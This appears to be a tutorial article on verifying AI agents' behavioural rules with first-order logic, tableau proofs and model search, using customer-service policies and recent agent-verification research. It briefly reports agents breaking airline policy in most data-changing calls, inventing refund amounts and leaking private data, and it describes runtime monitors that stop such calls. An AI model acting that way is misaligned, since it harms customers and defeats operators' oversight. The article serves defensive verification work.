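# Checking behavioural specifications of AI agents with first-order tableaux and finite model generation

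## What is being checked, and the logic it needs

A behavioural specification of an AI agent is a set of formulas stating what the agent may, must and must not do. The agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a booking system, a payment service or a customer database. First-order tableaux and finite model generation can test a specification before deployment. Both methods search for a situation in which all the formulas are true, and a tableau can also prove that no such situation exists.

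Two rules for a customer-service agent show why someone might want to check a behavioural specification. The first requires the agent to delete a customer's record before the conversation ends if the customer asks the company to delete it. The second requires the agent to keep a customer's record as long as that customer has an open billing dispute. Each rule would pass review on its own, but if a customer with an open dispute asks for deletion, the agent must break one of them.

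The two rules conflict only when a customer with an open dispute asks for deletion. If that never happens, an agent can obey both indefinitely. The question behind all such testing is whether any behaviour can satisfy all the rules. Answering it therefore requires both the rules and the facts the agent cannot control, such as who its customers are and what they ask for.

Real policies have problems of this sort, although outright contradiction seems to be rarer than silence or ambiguity. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined each clause of the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and found 17 places where a competent agent could defend more than one action. For example, the airline policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but a nearby clause allows cabin changes for every reservation,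 including basic economy. This leaves open whether an agent may upgrade the cabin first and then modify the flight. On the two benchmark tasks that depend on this question, three language models succeeded in 7 of 24 runs. Cao also has a category for clauses that are individually clear but contradict each other, but its only entry proved to be an error in the benchmark's answer key. A logical check can catch contradictions, but it catches silence and ambiguity only indirectly, because someone must choose a reading of the policy before there is a formula to test.

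### Three checks

"Checking an agent's rules" can refer to three different jobs. One is the consistency check, which determines whether the rules and the relevant facts can all hold at once. Because it concerns only the specification, a company can run it without access to the agent, even before choosing a language model.

A trace check tests whether a single record of an agent's past behaviour obeys the rules. This record, called a trace, lists the agent's tool calls and other events in order, with their arguments and results. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies this kind of check to recorded benchmark runs. Its monitors read the messages, tool calls and results, but not the model's internal reasoning.

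A consistency proof cannot establish whether the agent always obeys its specification, because that depends on every trace the agent could produce. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave the τ²-bench airline policy to an agent built on a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model. Of the agent's 353 calls that would change stored data, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy; under a more lenient reading of one clause about confirmation, the figure is 36.8%. The tools in such benchmarks carry out any well-formed call, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out, so a rule takes effect only when the model applies it.

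Rules can also be consistent but unusable. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a machine-readable rule, the result blocked every tool for an unauthenticated user, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no such user could ever be authenticated. The rule is still consistent, because an agent that never calls a tool satisfies it. To expose the defect, an engineer has to add a formula requiring the agent to make at least one tool call, and then no finite trace satisfies both.

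### First-order logic from the beginning

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and the relations among them. In *Tableaux for First-order Logic* (Endriss, 2006), relation symbols express properties and relations. For example, Disputed(x) might mean that customer x has an open dispute, and Owns(x, y) that x owns record y. Function symbols map objects to objects, so owner(y) could stand for the owner of y. A constant, such as a customer's name, is a function symbol that takes no arguments. Variables and constants are terms, and so is a function symbol applied to terms. A relation symbol applied to terms is an atomic formula, the smallest expression that can be true or false. Connectives and quantifiers build larger formulas from atomic ones.

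None of the symbols means anything until a structure gives it a meaning. A structure is a pair (D, I). D, the domain, is a non-empty set of objects. I is an interpretation, which assigns to each n-place relation symbol a relation among n objects of D, and to each n-place function symbol a function from n objects of D to one object of D. Given a structure, every formula gets its truth value from its parts:

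| Formula | In words | True in a structure when |
|---|---|---|
| R(t₁, …, tₙ) | the objects stand in relation R | the interpretation of R holds of the objects that t₁, …, tₙ denote |
| ¬A | not A | A is false |
| A ∧ B | A and B | A and B are both true |
| A ∨ B | A or B | at least one of A and B is true |
| A → B | if A, then B | A is false, or B is true |
| ∀x A | for every x, A | A is true whichever object of D x stands for |
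| ∃x A | for some x, A | A is true for at least one choice of object for x |

The row for "if … then" surprises most newcomers because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. For example, "if a customer asks for deletion, the agent deletes the record" is true of every customer who never asks. The two deletion rules can therefore both be true in a world where no customer asks for deletion.

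Endriss interprets quantifiers using assignments, which give each variable an object. The formula ∀x A is true under an assignment g when A is true under every assignment that differs from g at most in the object it gives to x. A sentence is a formula in which a quantifier governs every variable. Its truth doesn't depend on the starting assignment, so it is simply true or false in the structure.

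A structure with two objects is enough to see this at work. Let the domain contain two refund requests, a and b. Let Granted be true of a only, and Refused of b only. Take the sentence

∀x (Granted(x) ∨ Refused(x)).

With x standing for a, Granted(x) is true, so the disjunction is true. With x standing for b, Granted(x) is false but Refused(x) is true, so the disjunction is true again. There are no other objects to try, and the sentence is true. Now take

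∀x Granted(x) ∨ ∀x Refused(x).

The left half fails at b and the right half fails at a, so the whole sentence is false in the same structure, where every request got an answer but not all got the same one.

A model of a set of formulas is a structure in which every formula in the set is true. (Endriss calls any structure a model. Hähnle (1998), in *Tableau-Based Theorem Proving*, distinguishes the two terms, which helps when most of the structures one tries are not models of the formulas.) A set of formulas is satisfiable if it has at least one model. A formula is valid if it is true in every structure. A set of premises entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model of the premises.

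Entailment is a claim about all structures, and there are infinitely many of them, so nobody can test it by checking each one. The test becomes tractable because, as Hähnle states, premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises together with the negated conclusion are unsatisfiable. A search for models can therefore answer both questions. If it finds a model of the premises and the negated conclusion, that model is a counterexample. The two refund requests are such a counterexample, since they make "every request is granted or refused" true and "all are granted or all are refused" false. This settles an exercise that Endriss sets. With only one request in the domain, the second sentence would follow from the first, so the search must include domains of two objects to find the counterexample.

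An agent's rules are consistent if they are satisfiable. An engineer can also check entailment to find out whether the rules imply a prohibition that nobody wrote down.

### A trace as a structure

Nothing in first-order logic is about time or action. To describe behaviour, one makes events into objects. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, define a trace as a sequence of tool calls, each with its arguments and its result, and a specification as a first-order formula over traces. One of their rules, from the τ²-bench airline policy, forbids the agent to cancel a reservation unless it has first confirmed that the customer has flown no part of it. Here is a short trace to test against that rule:

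| Event | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | look up reservation R1 | booking record |
| e2 | confirm that no flight on R1 has flown | true |
| e3 | cancel R1 | done |
| e4 | cancel R2 | done |

The domain of the corresponding structure has six objects, namely the four events and the two reservations. Cancel is true of e3 and e4. Check is true of e2, and so is Clear, which records that the check came back true. About links each event to its reservation, and Before holds between any event and a later one. The rule then reads:

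∀c ∀r ((Cancel(c) ∧ About(c, r)) → ∃d (Check(d) ∧ Clear(d) ∧ About(d, r) ∧ Before(d, c))).

There are 36 ways to choose c and r from the six objects. The rule holds for 34 of them because the condition before the arrow is false. The remaining two are e3 with R1 and e4 with R2. For e3, the event e2 can be d. For e4 there is no such d, because the trace contains no check on R2, so the sentence is false and the trace breaks the rule. Without e4, the structure would be a model of the rule. The runtime monitor of He and colleagues does this kind of evaluation before every tool call, on the trace so far with the proposed call added, and would have stopped the agent at e4.

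The order of the quantifiers matters. As written, the formula allows a different check for each cancellation. If ∃d were moved to the front, one check would have to cover every cancellation in the trace, and an agent that cancelled two reservations could not satisfy the formula if each check concerned only one reservation.

Most of the airline policy cannot be checked by testing the arguments of each call alone. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a verifier that reads the whole dialogue, counts 43 separate requirements in the policy and classes 29 of them as dependent on the conversation or on the result of an earlier lookup. When events are treated as objects, these requirements can be expressed by adding relations. For example, He and colleagues use a data-flow relation to require that the amount of a refund derive from an earlier reservation lookup and not from a number the model made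 up.

A trace check evaluates formulas in a structure that already exists. A consistency check starts without a trace, so the search has to construct one, and it can construct anything the formulas allow. If they do not state that Before is an ordering, the search may report success with an impossible behaviour in which two events each come before the other. The specification should therefore include even obvious facts alongside the rules, such as that no event comes before itself, and that if one event comes before a second and the second comes before a third, the first comes before the third.

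Small differences in wording matter just as much. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give a calendar agent the rule that an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event. Suppose a translator takes "directly" to mean the next tool call. The email tool writes to one address at a time, so the rule is impossible to obey when a meeting has two attendees to notify. A consistency check would report the conflict once the facts included such a meeting.

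### Where tableaux come from, and what agent tools run

The tableau method grew out of Gerhard Gentzen's sequent calculus of 1935, a system for analysing proofs. In 1955 Evert Beth and Jaakko Hintikka independently put it to a new use. As Fitting recounts in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Tableau Methods*, Beth coined the term "semantic tableau" for a systematic search for a counterexample. He wrote formulas supposed true in one column and formulas supposed false in another. Each either-or case split the columns again, which made larger examples hard to read. Hintikka contributed the idea of a model set, a contradiction-free set of formulas broken down far enough that some structure must make them all true. Zbigniew Lis published a tidier notation in Polish in 1960, but it went largely unnoticed. Raymond Smullyan rediscovered it, and his book *First-Order Logic* (1968)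 made a single branching tree the usual form. Anellis, in *From semantic tableaux to Smullyan trees*, dates the development of those trees to 1964–1968. Hähnle finds little serious tableau software before the late 1980s, by which time resolution, a competing proof method, had long overshadowed tableaux. Fitting adds that logicians have mostly used tableaux to prove theorems, and less often to find models, although each branch of a tableau partially describes a model.

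Tools for language-model agents have used other methods. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that temporal logic was the dominant specification language and model checking the most common algorithm. In work by He and colleagues, the program verifier Dafny checks the proof obligations. *LEANGUARD* (2026) states 45 customer-service rules in the proof assistant Lean. *ToolGuardian* (2026) writes its rules as answer set programs and cautions that a deterministic rule may still be wrong. *MANTRA* (2026) is closer to a consistency check. It uses Z3, an SMT solver, to look for disagreements between a set of compliance checks and a formal model of the policy, over traces up to a fixed length. An SMT solver tests the satisfiability of formulas that can also use theories such as arithmetic or strings.

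Doshi and colleagues come closer still by modelling their calendar agent in Alloy, a language for first-order relational logic with an analyser that searches all structures up to a given size. Before they added rules to the model, the analyser soon found traces in which private data leaked into an outgoing email. Afterwards it found no such traces but still found useful ones, such as one in which the agent creates a meeting, moves it and notifies the participants.

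Yu and colleagues doubt that a prover or solver is necessary. They compared each candidate rule with the tools' argument lists and a few fixed tables, which was enough to repair or reject 37% of the airline rules that their language model had extracted and 13% of the retail rules. But most of the defects they describe can be found by comparing a single rule with the tool it governs. The clash between deletion and dispute involves two rules and a particular customer, so finding it requires a search over possible situations. Alloy and Z3 can do such searches. None of these systems uses a first-order tableau prover for this.

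## Writing an agent's rules as first-order formulas

Solvers and tableau provers need formulas, but companies write their policies in prose. To translate a policy into formulas, an engineer decides which objects exist, which relations can hold among them, which facts about the world to assume, and what the rules require. The choice of objects and facts can determine whether the rules conflict.

### Two policies as formulas

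The deletion rules from the customer-service example show the steps. The objects could include customers, records, disputes, requests and actions, but each extra kind of object needs extra formulas to connect it to the others. Two kinds are enough here: customers' requests and the agent's actions. Request(x) means that x is a request for deletion. For(y, x) means that action y operates on the record that request x names, and Delete(y) means that y deletes the record it operates on. Hold(x) means that the customer who made request x has an open billing dispute. The deletion policy then consists of two formulas:

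D1: ∀x (Request(x) → ∃y (Delete(y) ∧ For(y, x)))

D2: ∀x ∀y ((Hold(x) ∧ For(y, x)) → ¬Delete(y))

The formulas D1 and D2 are simpler than the prose rules. D1 omits the original deadline, the end of the conversation. This is safe if the structure describes exactly one finished conversation, because every action in the domain then happened before the deadline. The original also protected a record only while the dispute was open. Hold has no time argument, so D2 treats a dispute as open throughout. If disputes can close during a conversation, an agent might obey both prose rules by waiting for the dispute to close, and the formulas would be too strict.

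Like the prose rules, D1 and D2 conflict only if somebody with an open dispute asks for deletion. A third formula states that this happens:

∃x (Request(x) ∧ Hold(x)).

Let r be such a request. D1 requires an action a for which Delete(a) and For(a, r) are true, but D2, applied to r and a, requires Delete(a) to be false. So no structure satisfies all three formulas.

The second example is about a company that runs many agents and wants each of them under supervision. Every object in the domain is an agent, and Supervises(y, x) means that y supervises x. The supervision policy has three rules:

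S1: ∀x ∃y Supervises(y, x)

S2: ∀x ¬Supervises(x, x)

S3: ∀x ∀y ∀z ((Supervises(x, y) ∧ Supervises(y, z)) → Supervises(x, z))

Under the policy, every agent has a supervisor (S1), no agent supervises itself, and a supervisor also supervises everyone its subordinates supervise. A manager who wrote this in prose may have assumed that a human sits at the top, but the formulas exclude that because the domain contains only agents and S1 applies to all of them. If the domain included humans and S1 applied only to agents, a single human who supervised every agent would satisfy the policy. A later section proves that no finite company made up only of agents can satisfy it.

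### Soteria's airline formulas

A working policy needs more detail about tools and data. He and colleagues write theirs in a compact first-order notation, in which each quantifier ranges over the calls to one tool. In that notation, the cancellation rule from the previous section looks like this, with the names slightly simplified:

∀c : Cancel-Resv ∃c′ : No-Flown (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true)

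The sign ≺ means Before, rid is the reservation number the agent passed to the tool, and result is what the tool returned. The typed quantifiers abbreviate ordinary ones. "∀c : Cancel-Resv" means "for every c, if c is a cancellation, then …", and "∃c′ : No-Flown" means "there is a c′ such that c′ is a flown-status check and …". Arguments and results are functions of the call, so each call has exactly one reservation number.

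The other formula that He and colleagues present as an example concerns refunds:

∀c : Refund-Resv ∃c′ : Get-Resv (c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c.rid = c′.rid)

The wavy arrow means that data from the lookup's result went into the refund amount. To check this, He and colleagues keep a list, for each variable, of the tools whose results contributed to its current value. A variable computed from two others gets both their lists, and assigning a constant to a variable empties its list. A made-up amount therefore breaks the rule, but an agent that doubles the fare before refunding it still passes. In the Dafny version, the list contains only tool names, so an amount copied from a different reservation also passes if the agent looked up the right one too.

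The refund formula contains no ≺. This makes no difference when a monitor checks a recorded trace, because data cannot come from a call that has not happened yet. But a search for a model could construct a refund whose amount comes from a later lookup. To prevent this, the engineer has to add the axiom that if data flows from one call to another, the first happens before the second.

The formulas should also include facts about what the tools do. He et al. give each tool a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number. Anything proved from a contract depends on the tool behaving as the contract describes.

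The refund formula only illustrates the notation. He and colleagues wrote 98 other formulas for their experiments:

| Benchmark | Formulas | Some of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 24 | when the agent may cancel, how customers may pay, how much compensation they get |
| τ²-bench retail | 33 | identifying the customer before any change, cancelling only orders that are still pending |
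| Toolathlon (longer office and software tasks) | 41 | reading a file back after writing it, looking up a product before updating it |

A language model drafted the formulas from the policy documents and tool descriptions. The researchers inspected the drafts, went through each policy clause by clause, and wrote missing formulas by hand. They looked for gaps only among rules that govern changes to stored data and can be checked from a record of tool calls. This took a few hours per benchmark, most of it spent reading the policy and checking the drafts. Later, while auditing their results, they corrected some formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones.

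At least one error remains in the published list. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula for this rule requires the payment to be one of these two amounts, and a separate formula requires the agent to have seen a flight status of "cancelled" or "delayed". Neither formula connects the amount to the status, so an agent that pays $100 per passenger for a delay satisfies both.

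### How a translation goes wrong

If the translated formulas are too weak, they have models that the policy forbids, and the check can miss a real conflict. Formulas that are too strong can make it report a conflict that the policy does not contain. Because adding a formula to a set can only remove models, leaving out a fact or a rule can hide a conflict but never create one. Leaving out an exception can create a conflict because it makes a rule stronger.

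Missing facts are easy to overlook because human readers supply them without noticing. Suppose an engineer attaches holds to records instead of requests. The rules become "for every request, the agent deletes a record in response" and "the agent deletes no record on hold". These formulas have a model even if a customer with a held record asks for deletion, because the agent can respond by deleting somebody else's record. The engineer forgot to state that the agent must delete the record the request names. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* has a category for such omissions and gives the example of a translation that leaves out "Cats are animals". *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* also treats implicit background knowledge as one of the main difficulties of translation.

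Other errors involve only a symbol or two. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) includes swapped arguments and wrong connectives in its list of errors, which draws partly on an analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by students. If S1's arguments were swapped, it would mean that every agent supervises somebody, so the policy would forbid an agent at the bottom of the hierarchy instead of one at the top. If D1 had "and" in place of its arrow, it would mean that everything in the domain is a deletion request, including the agent's own actions.

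A translation can also omit part of a requirement. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested language models on a requirement that only the user who started a call may talk and all others may only listen. The models often wrote a formula that covered only the speaker or only the listeners. Some of the formulas looked plausible but stayed true when a system violated the requirement.

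The difference between "should" and "must" is hard to express in a formula, because a formula is either true or false of a trace. For example, if the rule that an agent should keep its replies short is written as a universal formula, every long reply violates it, and it contradicts any rule that sometimes requires a long explanation. If the engineer leaves the rule out, the check does not cover it. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports that obligations, permissions and prohibitions tend to come out alike when a language model translates an institution's policy directly into data constraints. Its method therefore classifies each sentence first and marks the resulting formula as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. The same study found that language models choose different names for the same relation from one run to the next. A consistency check can then miss contradictions, because a formula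 about Delete cannot contradict a formula about Erase unless a third formula connects the two.

Exceptions can produce false alarms. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe one from the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. Early in the document, the policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel although their flight operated. Later it lists special circumstances in which such passengers do get a refund, one of which is that the airline denied them boarding. Their automatic translation produced two separate rules:

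(Operated ∧ ¬Travelled) → ¬Eligible

DeniedBoarding → Eligible

The rules contradict each other for a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that then departed, just as D1 and D2 do for a request on hold. Here, though, the contradiction comes from the translation, and adding ¬DeniedBoarding to the condition of the first rule removes it. A prover can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check the original text to find out whether a contradiction comes from the rules themselves or from their translation.

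Writing every exception into every rule becomes tedious, so an engineer can instead write a default with a general escape clause, such as "if x is a request and not an exception, then …". The definition of Exception must then list the exceptions and state that there are no others. Otherwise the search for a model can avoid any conflict by making Exception true of the request that causes it.

Vague words raise a similar problem. "The agent must not send harmful messages" becomes ∀m (Send(m) → ¬Harmful(m)), but first-order logic does not determine which messages are harmful. If no other formula mentions Harmful, a model search can make it false of everything, and the rule will never conflict with anything. Replacing the word with a test that a computer can run can make the rule too narrow or too broad. He et al. translate a ban on "rm -rf or similar destructive terminal commands" as a ban on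 four strings (rm is the Unix command that removes files). The command "find . -delete" also removes files but contains none of them. Another of their rules, meant to stop the agent from deleting important files, forbids any command that contains both the letters "rm" and an extension such as ".csv". This also blocks a harmless command that contains "format" and ".csv", because "format" contains "rm".

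### What measurements of automatic translation show

Older results were poor. In a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated planning problems into a formal planning language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time but captured the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. They point out that verifying an agent against a wrong formula gives false assurance.

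Newer models do much better on at least some tasks. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), three open-weight models translated descriptions of constraints into formulas, most of which were equivalent to the correct ones. One formula from the smallest model allowed only 2% of the assignments it should have allowed. In a consistency check, a formula that strict could easily produce a false conflict. The researchers could detect the error because they had a correct formula for every task, which a company translating its own policy does not have.

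One substitute is to translate more than once and check whether the results agree. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, translate the formula back into English, formalize that English, and test whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. Disagreement reveals an error and helps locate the step that caused it, but agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, since both formulas may contain the same misreading.

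An and colleagues' system, which Amazon Web Services sells as a check on chatbots, turns a policy into variables and rules. When a chatbot answers a customer's question, three different language models independently translate the question and answer into those variables. In its strictest setting, the system approves the answer only if the three translations agree and the answer follows from the policy.

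An and colleagues tested this on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each. Of the 1,689 decisions, 10 were wrong approvals, which they report as a soundness of 99.4%. Soundness here is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 approvals, 5.6% were wrong. The system approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. With a single translation, it approved 28.0% of them, but wrong approvals rose from 10 to 27. They defend the trade-off by arguing that in regulated industries a wrong approval does more harm than a referral to a human.

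Nobody had corrected the translated policies in that test. For the Ryanair policy, An and colleagues compared the raw translation with one that people had spent several hours revising. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to none and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of a possible 44. About a third of the cases had not been used in the revision. Only the airline could answer some of the questions that came up. For example, the policy offers a refund after a delay of five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it.

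We can learn little from these figures about rules such as D1 or S1. An and colleagues' system uses logic without quantifiers, on the grounds that policies written for people rarely need complex quantification. A variable such as "is eligible for a refund" describes one customer at a time. This logic cannot express rules of the form "for every request there is an action", or He and colleagues' rules about earlier tool calls. The hours of manual correction that both groups report are better evidence of what a first-order translation would need.

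### The case for leaving the rules in prose

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue against translating some specifications into formal languages at all. They study the OpenAI Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Its meaning depends on the differences between "may", "should" and "must", and on defaults, exceptions and soft obligations, which formal languages tend to oversimplify. Automatic translation makes its mistakes on these distinctions, and translating the whole document by hand would take a great deal of expert work. The Model Spec also contains worked examples and advice on trade-offs, which often resolve apparent conflicts between bare rules.

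Their system, VeriSpec, therefore keeps the text in English and uses a language model as the verifier. It splits the document into 405 rules, each with a precondition, a postcondition, an authority level and the passages needed to interpret it. Higher-level rules override lower-level ones, so VeriSpec compares only rules at the same level. It sorts these by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. Claude Opus 5 then examines each group five times. To report a conflict, it must describe a concrete situation in which two rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that the surrounding text does not resolve the conflict. This is the same idea of conflict as in the deletion example, where the situation is a request on hold.

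VeriSpec reported 13 candidate conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed 5 of them, a precision of 38.5%. The run cost $55.62. When Xie and colleagues gave the same model the same groups but asked for conflicts without requiring the three-part argument, it reported 221, of which 3 were real. When they gave it the whole document at once, none of the conflicts it reported were real.

One confirmed conflict is between a rule against changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask to change and a rule that code should normally run. They conflict when a user asks for comments on faulty code and wants only the code back. A second confirmed conflict involves a parent who describes putting a child at risk and then asks for reassurance. One passage says that the assistant may follow norms of politeness, and another forbids flattery. This is not a conflict by the system's own definition, because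 an assistant that withholds the reassurance obeys both passages, so a satisfiability check would find nothing wrong. But a document that permits and forbids the same reply is still defective, and the verifier detected this because it read the passages in English.

If a sound prover derives a contradiction from D1, D2 and the existence of a request on hold, no structure satisfies all three, so no reviewer needs to judge whether the conflict is real. A formal refutation can also involve any number of rules, whereas VeriSpec looks for conflicts between two. A finite company can satisfy any two rules of the supervision policy but not all three, so a search for conflicting pairs would miss the conflict.

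However, the guarantee applies only to the formulas. The contradiction in the Ryanair formulas was real, but it did not reflect a conflict in the policy. A fair comparison with VeriSpec's 38.5% would count how many formal contradictions are also conflicts in the original text, which Xie and colleagues did not measure. All five of their baselines use a language model on the English text, so their case against formalization relies on argument and earlier work. They also did not measure how many conflicts VeriSpec misses. Even a faithful translation can preserve a mistake in the policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes the policy an agent receives from the one its operator needs, and an agent can follow the first perfectly while violating the second.

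The better approach depends largely on what the specification covers. Rules about cancellations, payments and deletions refer to events that a computer records, so an engineer can turn them into usable formulas in a few hours, but rules about flattery or tone do not reduce to such events. An engineer could also combine the two methods by having a language model propose a conflict and then formalizing only the rules involved. This would work well for another of VeriSpec's five confirmed conflicts, in which the Model Spec requires the assistant to obey local law and also to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. If a law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it, three short formulas are enough to derive the contradiction. They state that the law applies, that the assistant obeys it, and that the assistant discloses every omission the law requires.

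## Building a tableau in a fair order

A tableau begins with a list of the formulas under test. A prover breaks each formula into simpler parts and writes them underneath. When a formula allows two possibilities, the tableau splits into a branch for each. A branch, read from the top, is an attempt to describe a situation in which all the original formulas hold. If every branch contains a contradiction, no such situation exists.

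### The four kinds of rule

Smullyan sorted formulas into four kinds, according to what a prover may do with them. Cuconato (2026), in *Sequent-style tableaux for first-order logic*, uses the same kinds for these eleven rules:

| Kind | Formula on the branch | What the prover adds |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | A ∧ B | A and B |
| | ¬(A ∨ B) | ¬A and ¬B |
| | ¬(A → B) | A and ¬B |
| | ¬¬A | A |
| Disjunctive | A ∨ B | A on one branch, B on the other |
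| | ¬(A ∧ B) | ¬A on one branch, ¬B on the other |
| | A → B | ¬A on one branch, B on the other |
| Universal | ∀x A | A, with a constant from the branch in place of x |
| | ¬∃x A | ¬A, with a constant from the branch in place of x |
| Existential | ∃x A | A, with a fresh constant in place of x |
| | ¬∀x A | ¬A, with a fresh constant in place of x |

The prover needs to expand each conjunctive, disjunctive or existential formula only once per branch. A universal formula stays available for reuse, because it covers every object and new constants may still appear. If a branch has no constants, the prover can instantiate a universal formula with a reserved constant, since every domain contains at least one object.

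A fresh constant is a name that does not yet occur on the branch. Without this restriction, the prover would find contradictions between consistent formulas. Suppose one formula means that the company granted some refund request, and another that it did not grant them all. Both are true if it granted one of two requests. But if the prover named both requests b, the branch would contain Granted(b) and ¬Granted(b).

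A branch closes when it contains a formula and its negation. Cuconato lets a branch close only on an atomic formula and its negation, and proves that any tableau that could close under the general rule still can, because any other contradictory pair breaks down into atomic ones.

Equality needs two more rules. A branch also closes if it contains ¬(t = t) for some term t, and if it contains s = t, the prover may replace either term with the other anywhere on the branch. For example, a branch containing Hold(a), ¬Hold(c) and a = c closes after one replacement. Unrestricted replacement produces many new formulas, so efficient provers order the terms and never replace a smaller term with a larger one. In *The Hyper Tableaux Calculus with Equality*, Baumgartner, Pelzer and Furbach (2008) say that tableau provers fell behind other kinds partly because equality is difficult to handle efficiently.

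### A closed tableau for the deletion policy

The deletion policy from the previous section consists of D1, which requires a deletion for every request, and D2, which forbids deletions for requests on hold. With the added situation that some request is on hold, the complete tableau looks like this:

```
 1  ∀x (Request(x) → ∃y (Delete(y) ∧ For(y, x)))          D1
 2  ∀x ∀y ((Hold(x) ∧ For(y, x)) → ¬Delete(y))            D2
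 3  ∃x (Request(x) ∧ Hold(x))                             situation
 4  Request(a)                                            from 3, a is fresh
 5  Hold(a)                                               from 3
 6  Request(a) → ∃y (Delete(y) ∧ For(y, a))               from 1
 ├── 7  ¬Request(a)                                       closed by 4
 └── 8  ∃y (Delete(y) ∧ For(y, a))
     9  Delete(b)                                         from 8, b is fresh
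    10  For(b, a)                                         from 8
    11  (Hold(a) ∧ For(b, a)) → ¬Delete(b)                from 2
     ├── 12  ¬(Hold(a) ∧ For(b, a))
     │    ├── 13  ¬Hold(a)                                closed by 5
     │    └── 14  ¬For(b, a)                              closed by 10
     └── 15  ¬Delete(b)                                   closed by 9
```

The prover first uses the name a for the request on hold. It then applies D1 to a, which gives a conditional that splits the tableau into two branches. In the first, a is not a request, so the branch closes immediately. The second contains the required deletion, which the prover names b. Applying D2 to a and b splits this branch into three, where either a is not on hold, b does not operate on a's record, or b is not a deletion. Each contradicts an earlier line, so all four leaves close.

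The order of the steps matters here. The prover could have applied D2 right after line 5, but only with a in both places, which would have been sound but useless. The instance that closes the tableau contains b, so the prover can write it only after line 8 introduces b.

### Reading a model off an open branch

Now suppose that a customer asks for deletion but we no longer assume a hold. Line 3 becomes ∃x Request(x), and line 5 disappears. The tableau grows as before until line 13, where ¬Hold(a) no longer contradicts anything, so the branch stays open.

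It is not finished, because D1 and D2 are universal and the branch now has two constants. Applying D1 to b causes a split, and the prover can continue with ¬Request(b). D2 has three further instances. With a in both places, ¬Hold(a) already makes the conditional true. The two instances that ask whether b is on hold both allow ¬Hold(b). After that, no rule adds anything that the branch needs, and the branch contains these atomic formulas and negations:

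Request(a), Delete(b), For(b, a), ¬Request(b), ¬Hold(a), ¬Hold(b).

The branch gives a structure with domain {a, b} in which an atomic formula is true exactly if it appears on the branch. In this structure, a is the only request, b is the only deletion, b operates on a's record, and nothing is on hold. D1 is true because b serves the only request, and D2 is true because its condition is never met. The model describes the ordinary case in which a customer without a dispute asks for deletion and the agent complies.

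### Why a closed tableau proves a contradiction

A prover is sound if it never closes a tableau for formulas that have a model. In *Tableau Provers in Propositional and First-order Logic*, Platzer bases the soundness proof on the observation that if a node of the tableau has a model, so does at least one of its children.

To verify this, take a model of all the formulas on a branch and consider each kind of rule:

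- If A ∧ B is true in the model, so are A and B, and the model still fits the extended branch.
- If A ∨ B is true, at least one of A and B is true, so the model fits at least one of the two new branches.
- If ∀x A is true, A is true of every object, including the one that the chosen constant names.
- If ∃x A is true, A is true of some object d. The fresh constant has no role in the formulas already on the branch, so it can name d without changing the truth of any of them.

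If the original formulas have a model, at least one branch therefore always has a model. A closed branch has no model, because no structure makes both a formula and its negation true. So if every branch is closed, the original formulas have no model. The argument for ∃x A fails if the constant is already in use, because reassigning it to a different object could make an earlier formula false.

A closed tableau is always finite, so it can serve as a certificate that somebody other than its producer can check.

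### Why a fair search finds every contradiction

Completeness is the converse: if the formulas have no model, the prover will eventually close the tableau. The proof shows that a branch that never closes describes a model, provided that the prover has used everything on it. Hintikka's model sets make this precise. In Cuconato's version for formulas without function symbols, a set H of formulas is a Hintikka set over a non-empty set C of constants if it meets five conditions:

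1. H never contains an atomic formula together with its negation.
2. If H contains a conjunctive formula, it contains both parts.
3. If H contains a disjunctive formula, it contains at least one part.
4. If H contains a universal formula, it contains the instance for every constant in C.
5. If H contains an existential formula, it contains the instance for some constant in C.

Every Hintikka set H has a model, constructed as in the deletion example. The domain is C, each constant names itself, and an atomic formula is true exactly if H contains it. We then show that every formula in H is true, starting with the simplest. Atomic formulas in H are true by construction. If H contains the negation of an atomic formula, then by condition 1 it does not contain the formula itself, so the formula is false and its negation is true. If H contains a disjunction, it also contains one of the disjuncts,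 which is simpler and so already shown to be true. If H contains ∀x A, then by condition 4 it also contains every instance of ∀x A. These instances are simpler, so they are already shown to be true, and they cover the whole domain because every object in it is named by a constant in C. The other cases are similar.

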